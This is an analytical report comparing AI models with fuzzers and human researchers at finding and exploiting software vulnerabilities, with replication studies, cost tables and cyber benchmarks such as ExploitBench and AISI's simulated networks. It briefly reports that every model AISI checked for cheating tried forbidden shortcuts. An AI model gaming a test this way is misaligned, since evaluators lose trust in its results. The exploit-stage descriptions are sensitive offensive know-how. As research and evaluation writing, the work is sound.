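This law applies to running more of the same fuzzer. A tool that searches differently starts on its own curve, where flaws are still easy to find. In FFmpeg and the OSS-Fuzz projects, new flaws have already become hard to find by fuzzing. If a new tool produces a burst of discoveries there, that is good evidence that it finds different flaws, but poor evidence that it is better overall. The first fuzzer run on a program that only models had reviewed for ten years might produce a similar burst. AFL produced one in SQLite around 2015, and by 2024 Google Project Zero thought that AFL had reached a natural saturation point there.

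The burst is still valuable to defenders of heavily fuzzed code, since the same money spent on more fuzzing would find very little. But a model's easy finds will probably run out too, so forecasters should not assume that it will keep finding flaws at the rate of its first few months. The security firm AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each advance in tools exposes a new set of harder flaws. Each model's rate of discovery could fall while better models keep the total high.

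### Models and fuzzers in the same test

One of the best direct comparisons comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, where the finalists' systems found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzers missed. Most other studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a fuzzer with a similar one that uses a model.

In *SeedSmith* (2026), a model wrote starting inputs for AFL++, a successor to the fuzzer AFL. AFL++ had up to 24 hours to trigger each of 59 known flaws, and it was about three times as fast on average with the model's inputs. Most of that gain came from 16 flaws that it triggered only with them. On the flaws it triggered either way, it was only 1.46 times as fast, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate set of 23 targets, creating the inputs took 11 minutes and cost $5.28 per target.

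*SDLLMFuzz* (2026) gave equal hardware and time to AFL++ alone, AFL++ with starting inputs from a model, and a full system that also sent results back to the model. The full system found the most flaws in 24 hours on programs that read structured files. Its lead over the second setup shows that the feedback helped beyond providing better starting inputs.

Which fuzzer performs better can depend on the program being tested. *FunFuzz* (2026) tested compilers for 24 hours and found 14 distinct failures in GCC with a model-based fuzzer, against 9 for Kitten, a conventional tool. In Clang, Kitten found 26 and the model-based fuzzer found 24. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) reports a clear advantage over AFL++ in general, but almost none on a program that measures the speed of cryptographic calculations. Neither method found a bug in that program in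 ten 24-hour runs. The program does not read complicated input, so a model's knowledge of file formats was little help.

*Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) presents STITCH, which uses a model to work out how to test a software library. STITCH found 30 distinct bugs, while all the other tools together found 10. The existing OSS-Fuzz targets found none, which is expected because they had already tested that code. Most of the 30 bugs were in two especially buggy projects, so STITCH's advantage on a typical project was smaller than the totals suggest.

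The model-based tools differed even more in their false alarms. About 70% of STITCH's reports were real bugs, compared with 12% of PromeFuzz's and 2% of PromptFuzz's. Model fees per bug were $2.00 for STITCH, $3.46 for PromeFuzz and $300 for PromptFuzz. Those fees leave out people's time, and at a rate of 2% somebody has to read about 50 reports to find one real bug.

In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) show how much the selection of test cases can inflate an advantage. They used a small model to rank suspicious pieces of code for review and compared its ranking with a random ordering of the same list. On lists from their own search, the model's ranking put 7.5 times as many confirmed flaws in the top ten. But they acknowledge that this result is biased, because they had picked lists that contained a confirmed flaw and reviewers had worked through them in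 the model's order. On 75 published flaws drawn at random from other projects, the model put the flawed code in the top 25 only 1.4 times as often as a random order did, and readers should use this figure instead.

### Flaws per dollar, with people's time included

The most useful single number for a buyer is the total cost divided by the number of distinct, confirmed flaws. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports 41 new flaws that a model and a fuzzer found together, of which maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23. Dividing by 26 instead of 41 raises the cost per flaw by 58%.

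Suppose a team has $20,000 to search one library, and must pay for both the search and the review. Google says that sorting a single security report used to take its staff between 5 and 30 minutes or more. At 30 minutes and an invented wage of $120 an hour, each report costs $60 to review. All the other inputs in this example are invented too:

| | Fuzzer only | Model only | Half the budget on each |
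|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and model fees | $17,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| Reports to review | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Cost of review | $3,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Distinct confirmed flaws | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Cost per flaw, without review | $2,125 | $1,100 | $1,167 |
| Cost per flaw, with review | $2,500 | $2,000 | $1,667 |

In the last column, the fuzzer finds 7 flaws with its $10,000 and the model finds 8. Both find 3 of the same flaws, so together they find 12 different ones. Halving either tool's budget loses only one or two flaws because the last flaws found cost the most.

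The model alone looks best if the team counts only fees, but splitting the money between the model and the fuzzer is better once the cost of review is included. After the first $10,000 on the model, another $10,000 finds four new flaws if spent on the fuzzer but only two if spent on the model. If each review took five minutes instead of 30, the model alone and the combination would both cost $1,250 per flaw. Automating the checking of reports may therefore change the ranking more than cutting the model's price.

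Labs rarely publish enough to fill in such a table. De Wachter and colleagues quote one of the clearest prices. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1,213,430 in model fees and found 948 flaws, or $1,280 each. OpenAI's system also validated the flaws and wrote repairs, but the price does not include people's time or show what the same money would have bought in fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues report that several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000, but they don't give the total number of distinct flaws, so readers can't calculate a cost per flaw.

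The same method works for human researchers. At $120 an hour, the nearly $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would pay a specialist for about a month. Nobody seems to have given a specialist a month with the same code and instructions. Few of the reviewers who missed the flaw over 27 years can have spent a month looking for flaws in that part of the code, so their failure to find it is no substitute for that test.

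Anthropic's partners made looser comparisons, which Epoch AI collected. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. Both companies had free access to the model. Palo Alto's figure measures the effort replaced, so it does not show whether a year of human work would have found the same flaws.

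Purely human baselines are also becoming rare. Google had received more bug reports for Chrome by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and many of the outsiders who sent them probably used models.

### Newer models against older ones

Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models is much clearer for exploiting flaws than for finding them. For evidence on finding flaws, Epoch AI checked the public records of 21 organisations that had used the model through Project Glasswing. They published 142% more CVEs rated high or critical than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, and 262% more in May.

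Epoch AI cautions that spending rose at the same time. Anthropic's partners had their free credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A higher CVE count could therefore come from more spending, more flaws found per dollar, or both. If the organisations spent five times as much on searching as in 2025 (an invented figure), a total 3.6 times as high would mean they found 28% fewer flaws per dollar. Even that would not show that the new model was worse, because each further flaw tends to cost more to find.

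Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which had reportedly been checked with several AI scanners before. A direct test would give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview equal budgets on the same unpatched code. If that isn't possible, comparing the 21 organisations with similar ones that had no access would at least account for the general rise in CVEs.

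Epoch AI reports that in a later version of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, its successor Mythos 5 80%, and Opus 4.8, which is weaker at hacking tasks, 61.5%. These percentages are comparable with each other but not with the results from April, when the gap between models was much larger and Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6. April's 595 crashes in about 7,000 runs are a rate of only 8.5%, so Anthropic must have changed the targets, the number of attempts or the scoring since then.

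Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This fits the evidence better than claims of a huge leap in discovery or of no leap at all.

Mythos found fewer real flaws than Claude Opus 5 or the older Opus 4.7 in a test of flaws that cause no crash. In August 2026 the code-scanning company Semgrep tested for a common access-control flaw, in which one user can open another's records on a website by, for instance, changing the account number in the web address. Human reviewers had examined 275 suspected cases in four programs and judged 144 of them real. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of the 144, a recall (the share of real flaws found) of 13.9%. About 80%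 of its reports were correct, which ranked 5th of 17, but its recall ranked 15th. Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 38.2%, and Opus 4.7 had 23.5% with the same share of correct reports as Mythos.

Semgrep acknowledges that the terms were unequal. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's product Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw, while the other models in the ranking received a standard prompt. A language model judged whether Mythos's reports matched the known flaws, and fixed rules judged the other models' reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the ranking, found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst, so Claude Security might explain much of Mythos's low score. Semgrep also sells a competing product, but left it out of the ranking.

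GPT-5.6 Luna's recall of 34.5% would equal 49.7 of the 144 flaws, but a single run can't find a fraction of a flaw. Semgrep may have averaged several runs or scored the other models against a different number of flaws. Chance alone also gives Mythos's score a range of roughly 9% to 21%, which includes the scores of several models ranked near it but not that of Opus 5. Mythos's exact rank of 15th therefore means little, and its large gap to the best models is more informative.

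The result is directly relevant to a company deciding whether to buy Claude Security to find this kind of flaw, because the product missed about six out of every seven. It is much weaker evidence about the model itself, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model's lead on memory flaws carries over to access control.

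## What independent replications have shown

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, outsiders began trying to reproduce its results. People call several different things a replication:

- Confirmation checks that a reported flaw is real, as curl's maintainer did for the one described in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).
- Rediscovery tests whether another model can find a flaw that is already known, with more or less help.
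- Blind search repeats the whole process on code where nobody has marked the answer, and counts the cost and the false alarms as well as the finds.

Confirming a flaw shows that the lab told the truth about it, but not that the lab's model was needed to find it. If another model rediscovers the flaw, that shows it can recognise the flaw under the conditions of the test. Only a blind search, in which the model isn't told where to look, shows whether it could have found the flaw itself.

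### How much the April studies gave away

Three companies published rediscovery tests within ten days, and their headlines contradict each other. Differences in how much information the companies gave the models explain most of the conflict.

The replication in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gave the models the most help. Fort, the founder of AISLE, extracted the faulty functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD and sent each to cheap models in a single request, with no tools. The FreeBSD request also explained that the function handles network data whose length is set by the sender. All eight models found the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of mistakes, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had judged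 the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that gave the models less help. Vidoc told the model which file to examine, but the model itself divided the file into pieces, and a separate copy examined each piece. The copies could also read the rest of the code. Claude Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in every run but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

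Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file and asked each one eight times to find the vulnerability. No model fully identified either flaw. Semgrep then repeated the test with only the faulty function.

Two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took part in both the Vidoc and the Semgrep tests. The table gives the number of runs in which a model's main finding was at least partly the right flaw:

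| What the model received | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty function alone | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| The file, divided by the model | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The whole file at once | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The same model's success rate on the same OpenBSD file went from 0 of 8 to 3 of 3. If the two set-ups were equivalent, a split that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Dividing the file is probably the main reason for the change. Vidoc's prompt for FreeBSD assigned piece 30 of 42, which was the faulty function. The copy of the model that found the flaw was therefore in nearly the same position as AISLE's models, except that the model had divided the file itself.

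That supports Fort's argument that a well-designed system can isolate the right function automatically if someone has already named the file. Vidoc says scanning one file cost less than $30. FreeBSD's kernel directory has about 35,000 files, so scanning them all could cost as much as $1 million. A real search would have to choose files first, as Anthropic's did.

The prompts also differed. Semgrep split the OpenBSD flaw into three parts: a missing lower limit, a comparison that goes wrong when very large numbers wrap round, and the resulting crash. Even with the function isolated, the models mentioned the faulty comparison in only 4 of 40 runs. AISLE's hints told its models to consider wraparound behaviour, which pointed to the hardest part for Semgrep's models.

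The replications also graded answers differently. To earn full marks from Semgrep on FreeBSD, an answer had to state the maximum size of the overflow, which depends on a limit set elsewhere in the kernel. No model did, even though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism every time they saw the function alone. Semgrep also seems to have graded by key terms. One answer from DeepSeek R1 earned full marks on OpenBSD although it concluded that the code was safe, and Semgrep flagged it as a miss by hand. Vidoc was more lenient and counted an answer as exact if it gave the same root cause.

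Eight tries are also far fewer than the thousand or so runs Anthropic made on OpenBSD. A model that found the flaw in 5% of its tries would score 0 of 8 about two-thirds of the time. Semgrep's result therefore shows that these models don't reliably find the flaw when given a whole file, but they might still find it in a search as large as Anthropic's. None of the three companies ran Mythos Preview in its own tests, so nobody knows how that model would have scored in eight tries.

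None of the replications built the full FreeBSD exploit. Semgrep tested only detection, and Vidoc did not attempt the exploit. Fort told the models which defences were absent and asked how they would proceed. Their reasoning was good, but none found how Mythos Preview got round the exploit's main obstacle, a shortage of space. Several proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test.

### Six flaws and no hints

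David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version at University College London. They chose six flaws that they could link to Mythos from public records, including the ones in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg. For each flaw, they gave three models the file containing it, three times each, with tools for reading code but no internet access or hints. They compared every answer with the official fix by hand, and only 6 of the 54 attempts matched.

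GPT-5.5 produced five of the six matches. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and a memory flaw in FFmpeg in two. No model found the OpenBSD flaw in nine attempts.

The other two models are a poor guide to what was available in 2026. The study calls one of them Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, which was a year old by then. The other was an early version of Kimi K2. GPT-5.5's 5 out of 18 is therefore a more useful result than the total.

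Even that figure probably understates what GPT-5.5 could do. Each copy of the model had 15 minutes and could submit only one finding, and a real flaw other than the intended one counted as a failure. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 found another of the six flaws, which was in the same file. David and Gervais did not test files without flaws, so the study does not measure how many of the three models' 53 findings were false alarms.

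The old FFmpeg flaw from Anthropic's announcement has been the hardest to find again. Both of Vidoc's models got only partway in three runs each, and all nine attempts by David and Gervais failed. The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence than the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview can find flaws other models miss, though the FreeBSD flaw received much more attention because it gives an attacker full control. Anthropic made several hundred runs on FFmpeg, so the larger number of attempts may explain part of the difference.

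### False alarms on repaired code

A model that labeled every function vulnerable would have passed AISLE's FreeBSD test. Soon after Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired function, and the model still reported a vulnerability.

Fort called this a fair test and extended it, running six models three times each on the original and repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The usual explanation was that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a type of number that cannot be negative. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms, and three of the models raised one in every run.

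In the terms that statisticians use, the models had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of only 33%. To see what this would mean in a search, suppose that one function in a thousand is flawed (an invented figure). Let b be the share of functions that are flawed, s the share of flawed functions that the model flags, and f the share of sound functions that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

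s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With s = 1, f = 12/18 and b = 0.001, the result is 0.0015. In a program with 1,000 functions, the model would find the one real flaw and raise 666 false alarms. The table shows how much depends on f:

| Sound functions flagged | False alarms per real flaw | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 666 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

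The top row understates how well the models would do on ordinary code. The repaired function still copies network data into a small, fixed block of memory, and a single added check makes this safe. Most functions contain nothing that looks so suspicious, so a model that misses the significance of that check may still judge them correctly. Fort also thinks the prompt probably made the models more likely to report flaws.

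De Wachter and colleagues measured this difference with the scores from their small ranking model. Counting ties as half, a random flawed function scored higher than a random unrelated function without a flaw 73% of the time. It scored higher than a random repaired function 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 71 pairs of a flawed function and its own repair, the flawed version scored higher in only 30 and tied in 16. One repair changed a single term in the code and lowered the score only from 0.307 to 0.294.

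Even an ordinary false-alarm rate can be far too high when flaws are rare. At a standard cut-off, the same small model flagged 6% of sound functions and 15% of flawed ones. If one function in a thousand were flawed, only about 0.25% of alerts would be real. If a simple tool first narrowed the search until one function in 30 was flawed, about 8% of alerts would be real. This is the best argument for Fort's view that the system around a model matters as much as the model.

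In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues found that the usual collections for testing whether models can spot flawed functions contained many wrong labels and duplicates, so a model could succeed by recognising code it had seen in training. They built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, with nearly 7,000 flawed functions and about 229,000 sound ones. One model's F1 score fell from 68% on an older collection to 3% on PrimeVul. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and most of its alerts are real. On pairs of flawed and repaired functions, even GPT-4 did little better than guessing.

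PrimeVul shows how completely a good result can disappear when the test includes realistic numbers of sound functions and no duplicates. The AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep tests all used code the testers knew was flawed, and only AISLE also included a sound version. PrimeVul does not show that 2026 agents would fail in the same way, because its models judged each function in isolation and could not run anything.

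### From one file to a whole kernel

A week after the first tests, Fort's *System Over Model* reported a blind search using nano-analyzer, AISLE's free scanner, which is about 1,700 lines long. The scanner goes through every file with GPT-5.4-nano, which was then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. The model writes a briefing on where outside data enters the file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own reports over several rounds. It can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it cannot run anything.

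AISLE ran the scanner on 7.5 million lines of FreeBSD's kernel code in ten hours. Hundreds of reports passed the model's reviews. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-scoring ones, with help from other coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them in the same subsystem as the famous flaw, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory flaw that was about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting staff time.

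This is good evidence that a very cheap model can find new bugs in a well-studied system without being told where to look. It is weaker evidence that the model's search would have turned up the flaw Mythos Preview found, because Fort tested for that flaw separately, using only the file that contains it. Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. He argued that scanning a whole directory would give the same result because the scanner handles each file separately.

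Those tests also included the repaired file, which produced only one false alarm in 18 runs. Three of the models had also been tested on the single function earlier. With the scanner, their detections fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9, and their false alarms on the repaired code fell from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9. The reviews may have made the models more cautious in general, but the samples are tiny and a whole file is harder than one function. Fort counted only reports about this particular flaw, so the figures exclude any other false alarms in the file.

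In *System Over Model, Tested* (June 2026), the security trainer clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Neither run's final results included the famous flaw. Gemma 4 31B missed it and described a length check that did not exist. GPT-OSS-20b reported it, but the model's three reviews disagreed and the scanner dropped the report.

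When the failed steps were repeated, Gemma 4 found the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's report passed its reviews in 11 of 14. A forecaster who had read only about the first runs would have concluded that these models could not do the task.

False alarms were a more lasting problem. Gemma 4's first run ended with 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. clearbluejar read them all and found one real defect, which was a different bug from the famous flaw. clearbluejar then added a step that checks whether an attacker could reach the code, and this reduced the 30 findings to five. The step also kept the report of the famous flaw each time clearbluejar supplied it separately. But clearbluejar designed the step after reading those 30 findings, so it may work less well on other code.

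AISLE's commercial system has a better record than its free scanner. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities that AISLE found after FreeBSD had fixed the famous one. One of them lets an attacker on the local network take full control of a machine that runs common networking software. By his count, Anthropic and AISLE each have three public FreeBSD finds.

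The tied score suggests that Mythos Preview left serious flaws behind in FreeBSD, which Anthropic chose as its showcase, and AISLE's later finds in curl suggest that it left some behind there too. The tie does not show that the two systems are equally good at finding flaws, because neither company has said how much it spent on FreeBSD and the score leaves out flaws that have not been made public.

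The closest thing to a true replication came when AISLE reported a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and Anthropic independently found the same one. The April 2026 release that fixed the flaw, 63 days after AISLE's report, credited both companies. Neither was trying to reproduce the other's result, so hints and lenient grading cannot explain the match. But this is only one flaw, and AISLE does not say which models its system used to find it.

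Later academic and industry work has added blind searches with widely available models. In *Code-Augur*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had a model write its reasons for judging a piece of code safe as checks inside the program. A fuzzer then tried to make the checks fail. A failed check meant that either the program had a flaw or the model's reasoning about the code was wrong. The system found 22 new vulnerabilities in important open-source projects, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them by the time the paper appeared. De Wachter and colleagues searched more cheaply, using their small model on over 4,000 projects. They used stronger agents to check the results and confirmed 187 memory flaws.

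These searches show that people can find many real flaws without access to Mythos Preview, but not that those flaws were as hard to find as the ones Mythos Preview found. De Wachter and colleagues found nothing in the mature, heavily fuzzed code they searched, and most of their targets had never been part of OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic, by contrast, reported a flaw in FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed libraries in the world.

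### Failed replications can be wrong too

Research on fuzzers offers an older example of new tools that performed worse than claimed when outsiders tested them. From 2019 onwards, several groups published fuzzers that used a neural network to learn how changes to an input affect the path a program takes, and then to select which bytes to alter. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) used more than 11 years of processor time to compare such tools with ordinary fuzzers. It concluded that the original claims did not hold and that the ordinary fuzzers almost always did better.

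The researchers who built NEUZZ, the first of these tools, disagreed. In a 2024 reply, She, Pei and colleagues blamed the poor results on bugs and data collection mistakes in the re-evaluation. They reported that after correcting these problems, they found that NEUZZ consistently beat AFL. A reader who relied only on the 2023 study would miss this serious dispute about whether it tested NEUZZ properly.

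The problem goes well beyond neural networks. In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024), Schloegel and colleagues examined 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce the claims of eight, but could not fully do so. They also found that some researchers had obtained CVE numbers for bugs of doubtful importance, which made their tools look more useful than they were.

Failed replications of Mythos Preview's finds need the same scrutiny as the original claims. Semgrep got 0 of 8 with Opus 4.6 on OpenBSD, while Vidoc got 3 of 3 by using the same model differently. Semgrep's result was accurate, but only for the way it used the model. A failure is convincing only if the testers show that their set-up can succeed on a comparable task.

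### What the replicators sell

Fort's company sells a system that finds, checks and repairs vulnerabilities, and he argues that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc also sells a product that finds and repairs flaws, and it ends its post by explaining why companies need such tools in addition to a model. Semgrep sells a code scanner and concludes from its study that models do better when conventional software first picks out the suspicious code, a result it admits is "not unwelcome". clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building this kind of system.

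All four therefore profit if people believe that a powerful model is not enough by itself. That is a reason to discount their shared conclusion somewhat, although the table of results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supports it. Their interests do not explain the conflicting results, and Semgrep's finding that public models failed on whole files makes Mythos Preview look more impressive. Readers can also find the hints and grading rules themselves, because Fort published the models' full answers, Semgrep published its run-by-run scores, and Vidoc published some of its prompts.

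### Which claims held

Anthropic's claim that its public examples were real has held up. None of these studies disputes the FreeBSD, OpenBSD or FFmpeg flaws, and Fort, one of the most persistent critics of the announcement, says results of this kind are real.

The suggestion that only a restricted model could find such flaws is now plausible for far fewer of them. It is wrong for the FreeBSD flaw, which cheap models usually recognise when given the right file. One widely available model reliably found the OpenBSD flaw after dividing the file, though others failed. The suggestion remains plausible for the FFmpeg flaw.

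The critics' claims have narrowed as well. "Eight out of eight models" describes how well models recognise a flawed function when it is shown in isolation with helpful context, and most of the models that Fort retested could not tell that function from its repaired version. The two runs that clearbluejar made on a whole directory are a better starting point for estimating what an attacker could do with a cheap model. Both runs missed the flaw and, between them, raised dozens of false alarms. Repeating only the failed steps usually found the flaw, but an attacker would not know which steps had failed.

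These studies largely do not test Mythos Preview's exploits. Fort does not claim to match them and thinks defenders rarely need exploits, since they can fix a flaw without one. Semgrep's founder disagrees in Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026) and considers exploits the model's biggest advance, partly because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and lets the model discard false alarms. If he is right, the ability to write exploits also makes a model better at finding flaws, and rediscovery tests that stop at detection miss much of the difference between models. ExploitBench, a benchmark of browser exploits, tests exploit writing more directly.

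Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated its full searches with both Mythos Preview and a public model, using equal budgets and the same code with no flaws marked. The replications are therefore good reason to think that many people can already find flaws like the one in FreeBSD, but they give very little basis for estimating how many of the thousands of withheld flaws were equally easy to find.

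## Reading benchmark scores and government test results

Outside testers give several companies' models the same tasks and count the failures as well as the successes, which a lab's demonstration does not do. But they have to simplify the tasks, and two tests of "hacking ability" may have little in common. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the model was given at the start, which defences it faced and what counted as success.

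| Test | What the model receives | Defences | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | A small system with a weakness in it | Only those in the puzzle | Finding a hidden string of text, the "flag" |
| CyberGym | A program and a description of a known flaw | Hardly relevant, since a crash is enough | A crash that the repaired version doesn't have |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its fix | The engine's usual defences | Up to 16 steps, ending with running the attacker's code |
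| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Off in the main test | Running forbidden code by means of that flaw |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network, and hacking tools | Weak, with nobody watching | Stealing data from a protected database |

### From puzzles to networks

No model could solve the expert-level puzzles of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation and always has a solution. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised such puzzles for leaving out the monitoring that real attackers face. Testers also need to read the records of successful runs, because all five models that AISI checked for cheating tried forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's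 safety institute tried to cheat*.

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 old flaws in real software. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaw descriptions given to models are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. Even 95% may be too high, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. If any crash counts as a success, the best models succeed at least 95% of the time.

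Crashing a program is much less than taking control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process of exploiting a flaw into 16 steps and tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. (Brumley's group had built Mayhem.) A model first has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. It then has to gain control of memory inside the engine's own sandbox, get past that sandbox, and run code of its choice. Ordinary software checks each step. For example, to check that an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grading program stores a random number there, gives the exploit the address, and checks whether the exploit returns the same number.

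Each attempt on ExploitBench lasts up to 300 turns, and the main score combines the best results of three attempts. Even an attacker that earns a full score is still confined to the browser's outer sandbox, so the break-in is incomplete.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had two hours and one attempt per flaw, and received an input that triggers the flaw but not the fix. Academics designed the test, though the paper's authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped to run Mythos Preview on it.

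The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires 32 chained steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. The size of the budget strongly affects the results. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's research on its networks, found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

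### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 some sceptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Part of the confusion came from which version of Mythos Preview testers had used. AISI's first results, in April, were for an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its developers finished work on it. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 later got the same result.

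AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, which Epoch AI identifies as the version that Project Glasswing's partners received. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Six successes against three is weak evidence by itself. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results point the same way, but they also come from only ten attempts.

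The other problem was that both models were close to the maximum on many tests. AISI had only six puzzles that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted a limit on tokens.

A simple model of test scores shows how this hides differences. Let c be a model's ability and d the difficulty of a test, on the same scale. The expected score is then

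1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

Suppose one model is 4 points above the test's difficulty and another is 6 points above it. They score 98.2% and 99.8%, which look nearly equal. If the test were 5 points harder, they would score 27% and 73%.

ExploitBench was hard enough to separate the models. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in the main test:

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
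|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Controlled memory inside the engine's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts that encouraged the models to keep going, Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws, down from 18, and GPT-5.5, the best public model, still succeeded on none. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

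Mythos Preview also cost more, averaging $204 per attempt against $51 for GPT-5.5. With three attempts on each flaw, each of its 18 takeovers cost about $1,400. GPT-5.5 could have made four times as many attempts for the same money, but it failed in every run of the first two set-ups, so more attempts would probably not have closed the gap.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. An error in the line would shift both models together, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't make a tie likely.

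The index is better evidence than any single test, because a quirk in one test affects it less. However, it is not fully independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and a test Anthropic created, which uses programs that handle cryptocurrency. The index also does not measure the discovery of unknown flaws, so Epoch AI had to rely on CVE counts for that.

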